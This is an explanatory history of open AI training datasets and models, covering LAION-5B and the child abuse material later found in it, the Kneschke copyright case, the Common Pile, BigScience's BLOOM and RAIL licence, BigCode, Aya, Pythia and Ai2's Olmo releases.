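By 2022 researchers had large public text collections, such as the Pile and BigScience's ROOTS corpus, but nothing comparable for images. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, on 400 million image-text pairs, and released the weights but not the training data. LAION, a non-profit based in Hamburg, set out to build a public equivalent. Like EleutherAI, it organised its work on a Discord server, and some members lent their own computers.

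*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION built the dataset. LAION's software searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, the short description that web pages often attach to an image for people who cannot see it, and about 300 small cloud machines downloaded the images. Each machine processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion images would have taken roughly four to six months. The software discarded very small images and captions of fewer than five characters.

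Most of the remaining captions described their pictures badly, so LAION used CLIP to choose among them. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, *u*, and a caption into another, *v*. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the closer the score is to 1. LAION kept English pairs scoring at least 0.28 and other pairs scoring at least 0.26. This removed around 90% of the images and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English captions. The published dataset contained the captions, scores and web addresses, but not the images.

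The cut-off had a large effect on which pairs remained. Knowing Machines, a research project that examined the published scores, found that 16% of the pairs, about 937 million, scored within 0.01 of the cut-off and would have been removed if it had been raised by that amount. The pairs with the highest scores were often pictures of text whose captions repeated the same words, which suggests that CLIP scores were a somewhat unreliable measure of a good match.

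### Reproducing CLIP

LAION and its partners trained their own versions of CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open-source program, on 128 to 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs. They used the same designs and training settings as OpenAI, and tested whether the models could sort images into categories without further training. For each image, the model chose the category whose description scored as most similar to it.

| Design | Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Average of 35 tasks |
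|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 63.3% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 62.9% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2.32 billion | 65.7% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million | 68.3% | 55.3% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 67.0% | 51.5% | 48.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 75.6% | 69.0% | 55.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 72.8% | 59.9% | 51.8% |
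| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2.32 billion | 75.2% | 65.5% | 54.6% |

Schuhmann and colleagues concluded that their models matched CLIP. That is fair for ViT-B/32 but overstated for ViT-L/14, the largest design. Trained on the same number of image-text pairs as CLIP, LAION's ViT-L/14 scored 2.8 percentage points lower on ImageNet and 9.1 lower on ObjectNet. Training on nearly six times as many pairs closed most of the ImageNet gap but left a gap of 3.5 points on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet result matters because its creators paid people to photograph objects at home, so the pictures are unlikely to have been in Common Crawl. LAION's models did better than CLIP on other tests, including one made of sketches.

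A follow-up, *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), trained models on up to two billion LAION pairs and found that OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's models improved at different rates as they grew. The designs were identical and the training methods similar, so the researchers attributed the difference to the data. Without access to OpenAI's 400 million pairs, nobody outside the company can say which of their properties helped.

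The reproduction also wasn't fully independent, because LAION had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the training data. Schuhmann and colleagues thanked OpenAI for releasing the model and acknowledged that the dataset had inherited CLIP's flaws and biases. If OpenAI had kept the weights private as well, LAION would have needed another way to sort 50 billion images.

### Child abuse material in LAION-5B

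Schuhmann and colleagues warned that LAION-5B was not a finished product and recommended it only for academic research. They used CLIP's representations to filter out illegal images, but tagged pornography and other offensive material instead of removing it, so that researchers could study the data and choose their own subsets. They tagged around 3% of the images as sexual. Stability AI, which had helped to fund LAION, still used parts of the dataset to train the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion, and Schuhmann and colleagues themselves cited Stable Diffusion as evidence of the dataset's value.

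On 20 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Thiel's team started with links that LAION's own classifier had tagged as unsafe and checked the images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares a picture's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. PhotoDNA can match a picture even after small changes. The team also used cryptographic fingerprints, which match only identical files, searched for images that closely resembled confirmed CSAM, and ran automatic classifiers to find new candidates.

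The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. A different count, 1,673, appears in heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

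Even the largest figure is about one in 1.8 million entries, but it was probably too low. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the researchers as calling it "a significant undercount". Fingerprints match only images that investigators already know about, and a search that starts from tagged links misses images whose links were not tagged. The count does not show how much these images contributed to a model's ability to produce new abuse imagery, since a model might also combine what it learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children.

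LAION took the dataset offline and asked users to delete their copies. It said that it offered only links and had developed filters for illegal content before release. It then worked with Stanford, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, which supplied lists of known links and image fingerprints. LAION used these to remove 2,236 links. LAION (2024) released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August, eight months after the withdrawal. One edition was for general research and another, "research-safe", had additional filtering. LAION described the dataset as thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected material, but it could still include links to such material that were not on the lists.

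### Whether openness found the faults or spread them

In its original announcement, LAION defended publication by arguing that an open dataset would let people investigate dangers that might otherwise go unreported. Schuhmann and colleagues added that outsiders cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its training data if the data is secret. There was already some evidence that open data helps outsiders find problems. Outside researchers had criticised an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million pairs, and LAION improved its tagging of inappropriate content in response.

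Thiel's investigation supports the same argument. He could examine LAION-5B because anyone could download it, unlike the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Closed labs that scraped the web may have collected some of the same images, and may also have found and deleted them, but the public has no way to check.

Publication also made the problem much harder to correct. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that an open dataset of links is difficult to clean or withdraw because no central authority hosts the images. Fortune (2023) reported that the observatory wanted everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, and wanted download sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. LAION could request these steps but not enforce them. Copies of Books3 had already outlasted a takedown. A closed lab that finds the same images in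 its data can choose to delete its only copy and retrain the model.

Openness also did not lead quickly to action. Thiel's report appeared more than a year after the LAION-5B paper, and he told Tech Policy Press that someone else had raised the problem earlier, but nobody had acted. 404 Media found public Discord chats in which LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material.

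There is therefore a strong case that openness helps outsiders detect problems, but a weaker one that it helps correct them. Openness also doesn't explain why LAION published its dataset before checking it against lists of known abuse images. The observatory recommended running that check while collecting a dataset, using tools such as PhotoDNA or help from child-safety organisations. LAION eventually ran the check with help from such organisations, and still released more than five billion pairs. Checking first would have missed unknown images, but it would have kept many of the known ones out of other people's copies, and outsiders could still have audited the dataset later.

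### Kneschke v. LAION

The abuse images were illegal, but the copyright status of the ordinary photographs in LAION's datasets was unclear. In April 2023 the German photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in a LAION dataset and asked for their removal. LAION replied that it held only links, not copies, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024).

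That was true of the published dataset, but LAION had needed to download each image to compare it with its caption. Kneschke sued over this copy. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the picture came from a stock-photo website whose terms prohibited automated downloading. Freshfields summarises LAION's three defences: the copy was temporary, the law permitted text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), and Kneschke had implicitly agreed by putting the image online.

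The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the case on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION had reproduced the photograph, but that Section 60d of the German Copyright Act permitted this as data mining for scientific research. The court held that creating a dataset to release for free is non-commercial, even if companies later use it commercially. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) translates the judgment.

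The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and also relied on the research exception. A separate exception in European law also covers commercial data mining, but lets copyright holders opt out. The court considered the website's opt-out invalid because it was not machine-readable, according to Westphal and Preiss in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion’s scraping met copyright rules* (2025). The court allowed a further appeal, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice.

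If the ruling stands, it gives non-profit labs in Germany a stronger legal position than companies, which cannot normally use the research exception. But it is limited to the making of a dataset, not the training of a model, and it concerns an image that anyone could view online. The European research exception requires lawful access to the original, so it would probably not cover a collection of pirated books.

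### The Common Pile

EleutherAI tried to avoid the dispute with its next dataset, the Common Pile v0.1, which it built with Ai2, Hugging Face and several universities and released in June 2025. The contributors included Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2 as a student six years earlier.

Kandpal and colleagues accepted only works in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them for any purpose. This rule allowed Creative Commons licences that require attribution, for example, but not those that forbid commercial use or adaptation. They also excluded text generated by models trained on unlicensed data, because the legal status of such text was unsettled.

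The researchers could not apply the rule by reading licence labels alone, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant, which the researchers call licence laundering. They therefore used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. They used a program to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. But a marker might apply to a single photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest websites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed over 1.1 million of their videos. Many other public datasets carry an open licence that covers only the collection, while the writers keep the rights to the individual documents.

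The result was 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including government documents, patents, old books, research papers and the openly licensed part of The Stack v2, a code collection from the BigCode project. The team warned that some mislabelled work had probably slipped through. People who chose an open licence also may not have had AI training in mind.

The researchers compared the Common Pile with several other datasets by training identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, and beat the model trained on the original Pile on most tests. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, scored highest on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on tests of school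 and academic knowledge and poorly on tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suspected that the dataset had too few personal blogs, hobby pages and articles about sport.

The two larger models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, each have 7 billion parameters. Comma v0.1-1T was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training length, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at coding. Comma v0.1-2T was trained on twice as many tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. At this scale, leaving out unlicensed text seems to have reduced overall performance only a little, though it changed what the models were good at.

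However, the rivals were about two years old, and developers had since moved to much longer training runs. Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored higher than Comma on most tests. By the usual rule of thumb, it used about 40 times as much training compute as the smaller Comma run. The Common Pile may not contain enough text for Comma to catch up. At the original Pile's average of 0.29 tokens per byte, the Common Pile's 7.6 terabytes come to about 2.2 trillion tokens before filtering, and the 2-trillion-token run used some sources as many as 16 times.

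## Large volunteer collaborations: BigScience, BigCode and Aya, 2021 to 2024

EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3 because it depended on whatever computers companies would lend it. BigScience's founders secured time on a supercomputer before recruiting people to use it. Between January 2021 and July 2022, they and several hundred volunteers planned, trained and released BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3. BigCode later took a similar approach to computer code, and Aya to data that teaches models to follow instructions.

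### A supercomputer and 30 working groups

BigScience began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a national supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. According to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues in *BigScience* (2022), the founders objected that companies were training large models in private, without oversight from researchers or the people most likely to be harmed. Their application for computing time promised openness, inclusion and responsibility.

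More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the released work for only 365 of them. Linåker and colleagues cite a figure of over 1,000 contributors from 66 nations, which probably describes the wider membership.

The project started with ten proposed working groups and ended with 30, on subjects such as data, model design, engineering, evaluation and law. Each had a few chairs, and members could start new groups. Some groups, including those on biomedical and historical texts, did not contribute directly to BLOOM. The organisers welcomed these groups because they wanted participants to benefit from their own research as well as work on someone else's model.

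Members talked on Hugging Face's Slack and kept working documents in a shared folder that everyone could read. They settled many technical questions on GitHub, and the chairs held a call every two weeks. The organisers favoured written discussion because participants lived on almost every continent, but they still needed live meetings for subtler points.

BigScience made decisions by consensus. A group moved ahead once it had addressed the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise. This was slow, and the supercomputer was available only at certain times. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own paid staff, and Akiki and colleagues thought it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded without this help. They don't describe Hugging Face overruling anyone. But Linåker and colleagues note that the company coordinated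 the project, and it also ran the Slack and employed the two programme managers.

The ethical charter was meant to give such a varied group some shared commitments. Its drafters distinguished intrinsic values, which they expected to last, from extrinsic values, which served the intrinsic ones and could change. For example, inclusivity was intrinsic, and working across disciplines was an extrinsic value that supported it. Few people joined the discussion until a first draft existed. The organisers put the final version to members in a questionnaire. This reached people who had no time for long debates, but it left less room for disagreement over individual points. The charter later shaped how BigScience chose its data and licensed its model.

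### ROOTS, a dataset chosen partly by hand

BigScience asked speakers of each language to help choose its training data, whereas EleutherAI had relied mostly on a small group's judgement to choose the contents of the Pile. According to *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024), organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any three or more fluent speakers add another if they agreed to choose sources and guide the processing. Volunteers found 252 sources, many at hackathons run with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers also set the thresholds for filtering out spam and broken text in their own languages.

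The resulting dataset, ROOTS, contains 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Hand-picked sources did not provide enough text, so 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of filtered web pages. English makes up about 30% of the bytes, while all the Niger-Congo languages together, including Swahili and Yoruba, make up about 0.03%.

The data group wanted a permanent institution to look after the data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Data Stewardship Organization, through which data owners, the people described in the data and developers would jointly decide how to use it. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia had warned that fully open data could itself be exploitative, since well-funded outsiders might take a community's language data and keep the profits.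 The proposal therefore included rights to refuse and to share in the benefits.

BigScience could not set up this organisation before training began, but it asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission and tracked each source separately until late in the processing. It judged that it could publish only 223 of the 498 component datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with their owners. Researchers who wanted to study the rest had to apply for access. BLOOM therefore doesn't qualify as a fully open model, even though BigScience documented the training data in unusual detail.

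### Training BLOOM

BigScience trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 366 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly a quarter more than GPT-3. The run used 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs, with another 32 in reserve, for about three and a half months. It caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing, and most of the rest came from trial runs and testing.

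A trial of a 104-billion-parameter model on older GPUs kept failing because the loss suddenly jumped and never recovered. The engineers suspected the number format, which could not represent very large values. For the final run they switched to a format with a wider range, and the loss jumped only once and quickly recovered. They also kept an extra normalisation step that had steadied the earlier trial, despite evidence from smaller models that it hurt performance on tasks where the prompt contained no examples. They later acknowledged that the new number format might have made this step unnecessary.

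BigScience live-tweeted BLOOM's training (InfoQ, *BigScience Releases 176B Parameter AI Language Model BLOOM*, 2022), and its engineers published a log of every problem they met. One or two GPUs failed each week, but the team lost little time because it saved a checkpoint every three hours and had spare machines.

While BLOOM was training, other researchers published new findings on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, an increase of about 7%. The total was still only about two tokens per parameter.

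### How BLOOM compared with GPT-3 and OPT

BigScience's model, BLOOM, matched GPT-3 in size but did not clearly improve on its quality in English. On HELM, a set of English tests run by researchers at Stanford University, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and J1-Grande, a commercial model with only 17 billion parameters. It was less accurate than Meta's OPT-175B and newer versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. One likely reason is that BLOOM was trained on much less English text than GPT-3.

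On another group of six English tests, BLOOM generally scored below OPT when given no worked example. With one example, it beat OPT on four tests and matched it on the other two. BigScience inferred that training on many languages had not hurt the model's performance in English. This conclusion is too strong, because both models averaged close to chance on most of these tests.

The comparison is clearer on code. BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, on the first attempt. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 15.4% with about a seventh of BLOOM's training compute. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex, a specialised code model, solved 28.8%.

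BLOOM was more useful for work across languages. It wrote better summaries than OPT in several languages, though OPT had trained mainly on English. BigScience also compared BLOOM's translations with those of M2M-100, a dedicated translation model with just 615 million parameters. The scores below measure overlap with human translations, and higher is better. BLOOM received one example before each translation.

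| Language | Text in ROOTS | Into English: BLOOM / M2M-100 | From English: BLOOM / M2M-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 208 GB | 45.6 / 37.2 | 45.0 / 42.0 |
| Hindi | 25 GB | 35.1 / 27.9 | 27.2 / 28.1 |
| Swahili | 0.24 GB | 37.4 / 30.4 | 20.5 / 26.9 |
| Yoruba | 0.09 GB | 4.1 / 4.2 | 2.6 / 2.2 |

BLOOM translated from Hindi and Swahili better than into them, and it could barely translate Yoruba at all. BigScience reported very poor translation between Swahili and Yoruba, and attributed this to having fewer than 50,000 tokens of each language. That count can't be right, because BigScience's inventory lists 236 MB of Swahili and 90 MB of Yoruba, enough for millions of tokens. The results suggest Yoruba was the main obstacle, since BLOOM translated Swahili into English well.

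BLOOM's results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When it translated English into French without an example, its score ranged from 7.9 to 22.0. It often answered in the wrong language or kept writing after finishing the translation. BigScience reduced such problems with BLOOMZ, a version trained further on 83 existing datasets that volunteers had rewritten as instructions. BLOOMZ did much better on unfamiliar tasks without examples, but its HumanEval score fell to 12.1%.

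### The RAIL licence, clause by clause

When BigScience released BLOOM, it had to reconcile openness with responsibility, both of which were in its charter. It put the source code under the Apache 2.0 licence and wrote a new licence for the weights. The new licence, dated 19 May (BigScience, 2022), has 12 clauses and an attachment.

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defines terms. Fine-tuning and distillation both count as ways of using the model |
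| 2 and 3 | Grant free worldwide copyright and patent licences. The patent licence ends for anyone who sues over patents in the model |
| 4 | Allows people to share the model, alter it or sell access to it on their own terms, if they pass on the use restrictions |
| 5 | Forbids the uses listed in the attachment and requires users to bind their own users to the same list |
| 6 | Claims no rights in the model's output, and holds the user accountable for it |
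| 7 | Reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version |
| 8 | Gives no right to use BigScience's trademarks |
| 9 and 10 | Exclude warranties and most liability |
| 11 | Lets people who share the model offer their own warranty at their own risk |
| 12 | Keeps the other clauses in force if a court strikes one out |

The attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Restriction (e) forbids publishing generated text without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote it. Others cover medical advice and predictions about who will commit a crime.

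Clauses 4 and 5 of the BLOOM licence work together like the share-alike terms in some software licences. A company may build a commercial product on BLOOM, but its contract with customers must repeat the licence's restrictions, and so must any contract those customers make with later users. The licence was more permissive than OPT's, which allowed only research use.

### Whether the restrictions can work

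Critics of the licence objected that it wasn't open source, because it removes the freedom to use the model for any purpose. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classes it as "Proprietary Free" in its entry *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*. A more sympathetic contributor to juliaferraioli's forum thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, argued that BigScience had shared so much of its code and method that anyone with enough computing power could train their own model and escape the restrictions, though he admitted that very few people had enough.

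Licences of this kind are also hard to enforce. Sonar, a software company, warned in a legal analysis of general pitfalls in using copyright licences to regulate ethics. Clause 7, for example, is difficult to apply to downloaded weights. BigScience could cut off a user of a service it controlled, but it had no remote access to weights downloaded to a private computer. It would also have to discover the misuse and identify the person responsible before it could sue.

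The licence is also weak because its licensor is "the participants of BigScience", an informal group that never became a legal entity. It is unclear who among several hundred volunteers would pay for a lawsuit. Hugging Face, which ScanCode LicenseDB lists as the licence's owner, is perhaps the most plausible candidate.

A license restriction can also affect harmless work. In the feedback thread that yjernite opened, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher complained that restriction (e), which requires machine-generated text to be labelled as such, affected his whole field, linguistic steganography. Its practitioners hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, and the label makes that difficult.

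The RAIL Initiative replied to several of these points in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduced a version of the licence for use with any model. It explained that "open" meant free access and free redistribution, and conceded that the original name had left people unsure whether they could share BLOOM at all. It left enforcement to whoever released a model. It argued that the restrictions deter misuse even without active enforcement, because enforcement always remains possible, but acknowledged that this might not be enough in some cases. Anyone with a harmless but forbidden use could ask the licensor for an exception.

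The deterrence argument is plausible for a company with lawyers and customers, which has something to lose from breaking a contract, but weak for an anonymous scammer. RAIL therefore probably restrains ordinary businesses more than the users BigScience was most worried about, although a business might try some of the forbidden uses, such as automated medical advice. Other developers found the compromise attractive, and Stability AI used an adapted version of the licence for Stable Diffusion.

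### BigCode and the right to opt out

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced BigCode in September 2022. The project aimed to match Codex, which was then available only through OpenAI's paid service. Its organisers kept BigScience's working-group structure but managed the project more tightly. The two companies signed a formal agreement and jointly led a steering committee, which made the decision when a working group could not agree. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit.

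Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) documented these rules in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, which is based on the cards that developers publish to describe their models. It records who makes decisions, who pays, what the project cost and how it handles other people's data. By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants. The companies' employees did the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and Hughes and colleagues estimated that volunteers gave at least as much time. If that minimum were spread evenly, each participant would have given less than half an hour a week.

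ServiceNow collected 5.28 billion files from GitHub, and BigCode filtered them to create The Stack, a 6.4-terabyte dataset of code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. Hughes and colleagues write that they kept only licences without an attribution clause, but this is inconsistent with The Stack's terms of use, which require people to respect attribution clauses where they apply. BigCode also built a search tool so that users could check whether a model had copied someone's code and find the original.

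Many programmers had chosen their licences before anyone trained language models on code, so BigCode launched "Am I in The Stack", a website where they could enter their GitHub username to see which of their projects the dataset contained. They could then request removal through GitHub in two clicks. BigCode checked that the username on the request matched the owner's and left the code out of later versions. Anyone who had downloaded The Stack had to agree to update their copy.

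By the time BigCode prepared the data for its main model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. Hughes and colleagues do not report how many programmers had code in The Stack, but with billions of files in the original collection, the share who opted out must have been tiny. The low number could mean that programmers were content or that few had heard of the tool, which had been running for about three months. In interviews and workshops, 50 people expressed mostly neutral or positive feelings, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out. But BigCode recruited them through the Alan Turing Institute and open-data events, where people are likely to favour sharing. Some of the 44 said that BigCode should have asked permission first or paid them.

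The opt-out tool also had technical limits. An opt-out would not cover any copies of a programmer's code that other people had legally included in their own projects, and developers cannot reliably remove the effect of particular files from a model already trained on them.

BigCode paid 1,399 crowd workers a total of $39,000 to label examples of passwords, email addresses and other private details, then trained a program to find and mask the rest. StarCoderBase, the general version of the model, has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, about 65 per parameter. Hughes and colleagues reported that the StarCoder models matched or beat the OpenAI model they had targeted on several coding tests. BigCode released the weights in May 2023 under its own RAIL licence, which restricts uses such as writing malware.

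### Aya and instructions from native speakers

BLOOMZ was trained to follow instructions largely on academic datasets, which contain few of the questions people actually ask in languages such as Yoruba. Cohere For AI, the non-profit research arm of the AI company Cohere, started Aya in 2023 to collect such questions from fluent speakers. About 3,000 people from 119 countries took part.

Aya's volunteers worked on a website built for the project. They could write a question and answer in their own language or correct an existing pair, which was often a stiff machine translation. They also rated each other's work. By the project's own count, they produced about 204,000 pairs in 65 languages, an average of nearly 70 per person. Each task was small and independent, so a volunteer could contribute for ten minutes without knowing how to train a model.

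Cohere For AI combined these pairs with a much larger body of existing datasets that it had converted into instructions or machine-translated. The full collection had 513 million examples, of which volunteers wrote about 0.04%. The developers avoided the cost of pretraining by using this material to fine-tune mT5, a multilingual model that Google had already released. They released the Aya model in February 2024 and reported that it covered 101 languages and beat BLOOMZ on most tests. That comparison does not show how much the handwritten examples contributed, because BLOOMZ and Aya had different base models and most of Aya's training examples came from elsewhere. The volunteers' clearest achievement was the dataset itself, which other developers could reuse for languages with little instruction data.

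### The cost of coordination

Akiki and colleagues accepted that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. The engineers and some of the model designers could have filtered the OSCAR corpus and started the run. The larger group made BigScience more representative and produced at least 16 further papers, but it also made the work harder to plan. Ideally, the data governance group would have settled its rules before anyone gathered data, and all the data would have been gathered before the analysis began. Because the supercomputer was booked, the groups had to do much of this at the same time.

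BigScience's informality let employees of technology companies join without asking their managers to approve a formal partnership, but it also had drawbacks. Cautious legal departments kept some employees away, and BigScience couldn't pay volunteers or cover expenses other than computing, so progress depended on how much free time people had.

In a survey at the end of the project, participants rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late struggled to navigate the many channels, and many wanted firmer direction. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project. Only 24 people answered, and those who had stopped participating were probably less likely to reply. Akiki and colleagues, who were participants themselves, recommended that future projects hire programme managers early.

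No later group has clearly repeated BigScience's combination of a public supercomputer, open registration and consensus across dozens of working groups. BigCode came directly out of BigScience, but it had stricter entry rules, used corporate computers and had a committee to settle disputes. Aya attracted more contributors by giving them a narrower job. Linåker and colleagues present Marin as building on BigScience's precedent, but Marin works through GitHub.

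## Models built to be studied: Pythia, Olmo and K2, 2023 to 2026

By early 2023 Meta, BigScience and others had released large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to build one to study one. The group announced that its members could now return to the questions that had first interested them, such as what happens inside a model and how it learns. It also became a non-profit research institute, because few people could keep up serious research on top of a full-time job. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, an AI safety organisation.

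To study how a model learns, such as when an ability appears, researchers need checkpoints from throughout training and a record of the data the model had been trained on by each one. No public family of models provided both at every size, so EleutherAI built one that did.

### Pythia: one data order, eight sizes

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens.

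Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first was saved before training, the next ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step. EleutherAI also released a program that reconstructs the exact data used at each step, so researchers can look up which data a checkpoint had been trained on. Some of the BLOOM models had only eight checkpoints, and some of Meta's OPT models had only two.

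EleutherAI trained the 16 Pythia models on hardware provided by Stability AI. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 8.9 × 10²² operations in total, 1.5 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B, so EleutherAI did not choose small models because it lacked computing power.

The researchers gave up some performance to keep the models comparable. For example, they used the same layer design in every model, although earlier work had found that this design hurt models below about 6 billion parameters. To their surprise, the models still did about as well as OPT models of the same size. The paired sets also gave more evidence on whether removing duplicate training data helps, a question GPT-NeoX-20B had left open. Again, it brought no clear benefit.

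### Does it matter when a model reads a passage?

Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. Several of the researchers expected a model to memorise more of the text used late in training, because there would be less time to blend it with everything else. If so, developers could have protected sensitive passages by moving them to the start of training.

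To test this, Biderman and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of each sequence in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised passages in successive batches, in the order in which the model had read them. If the order made no difference, memorised passages would turn up at random but at a constant average rate. The chance of finding exactly *n* of them in a batch would follow a Poisson distribution:

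P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

Here λ is the average number per batch. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this formula very closely, so a passage's position had little effect on whether the model memorised it. The researchers still suggested putting the most sensitive text first, because developers might then notice the memorisation before the run finished.

The researchers tested only one passage length, chosen "largely arbitrarily", because trying every reasonable length would have taken about as much compute as retraining all the models. Even so, nobody outside Meta could attempt the same experiment on Llama, because its training data is private.

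In a second experiment, the researchers took four models back to a checkpoint with 7% of training left, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished training again. The models then gave fewer stereotyped answers on WinoBias, a test of which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, shifted to the opposite stereotype. Since nothing else had changed, the pronouns must have caused the difference, a conclusion that comparing two models trained on different datasets could not have established.

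### From the first OLMo to Olmicro

Ai2 wanted models that researchers could study in the same way but that could also compete with current ones. Its first OLMo, in 2024, had 7 billion parameters. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by one of the model's developers, Ai2 published the exact training data and four versions of the model that started from the same weights, including some trained on AMD and Nvidia chips.

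OLMo 2 grew to 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. This took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times GPT-3's training compute. Ai2 went further with Olmo 3 in November 2025, releasing the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training, which it calls the "model flow".

| Stage of Olmo 3 | What the stage is for | Published data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General knowledge and language | Dolma 3 Mix |
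| Midtraining | A more selective mixture, to strengthen particular skills | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix |
| Long-context training | Handling long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating good responses | Dolci SFT |
| Preference training | Favouring the better of two responses | Dolci DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Earning rewards for good answers | Dolci RL |

Ai2's *Olmo 3* argues that many useful changes to a model have to happen in the middle of this sequence. A hospital group, for instance, could add medical papers at midtraining instead of trying to teach medicine to a finished chatbot.

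Ai2 compared its models with others on its own choice of tests:

| Ai2 model | Compared with | Ai2's result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini (closed) | Ahead |
| Olmo 3-Base, 7B and 32B | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 (open-weight) | Competitive |
| Olmo 3-Instruct 7B | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 (open-weight) | Equal or ahead |
| Olmo 3-Instruct 7B | Qwen 3 (open-weight) | Behind, with a narrower gap than before |
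| Olmo 3-Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B (open-weight) | Behind, after training on about a sixth as many tokens |

The first row comes from Ai2's *OLMo 2*. The developer wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models must be competitive and not "just replications of models that came out 6 to 12 months ago". Olmo 3 had mixed success by that standard. The open-weight models it matched were eight to 16 months old, and it trailed Qwen 3, which was about seven months old. Three weeks after Olmo 3, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, which did better on several tests after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

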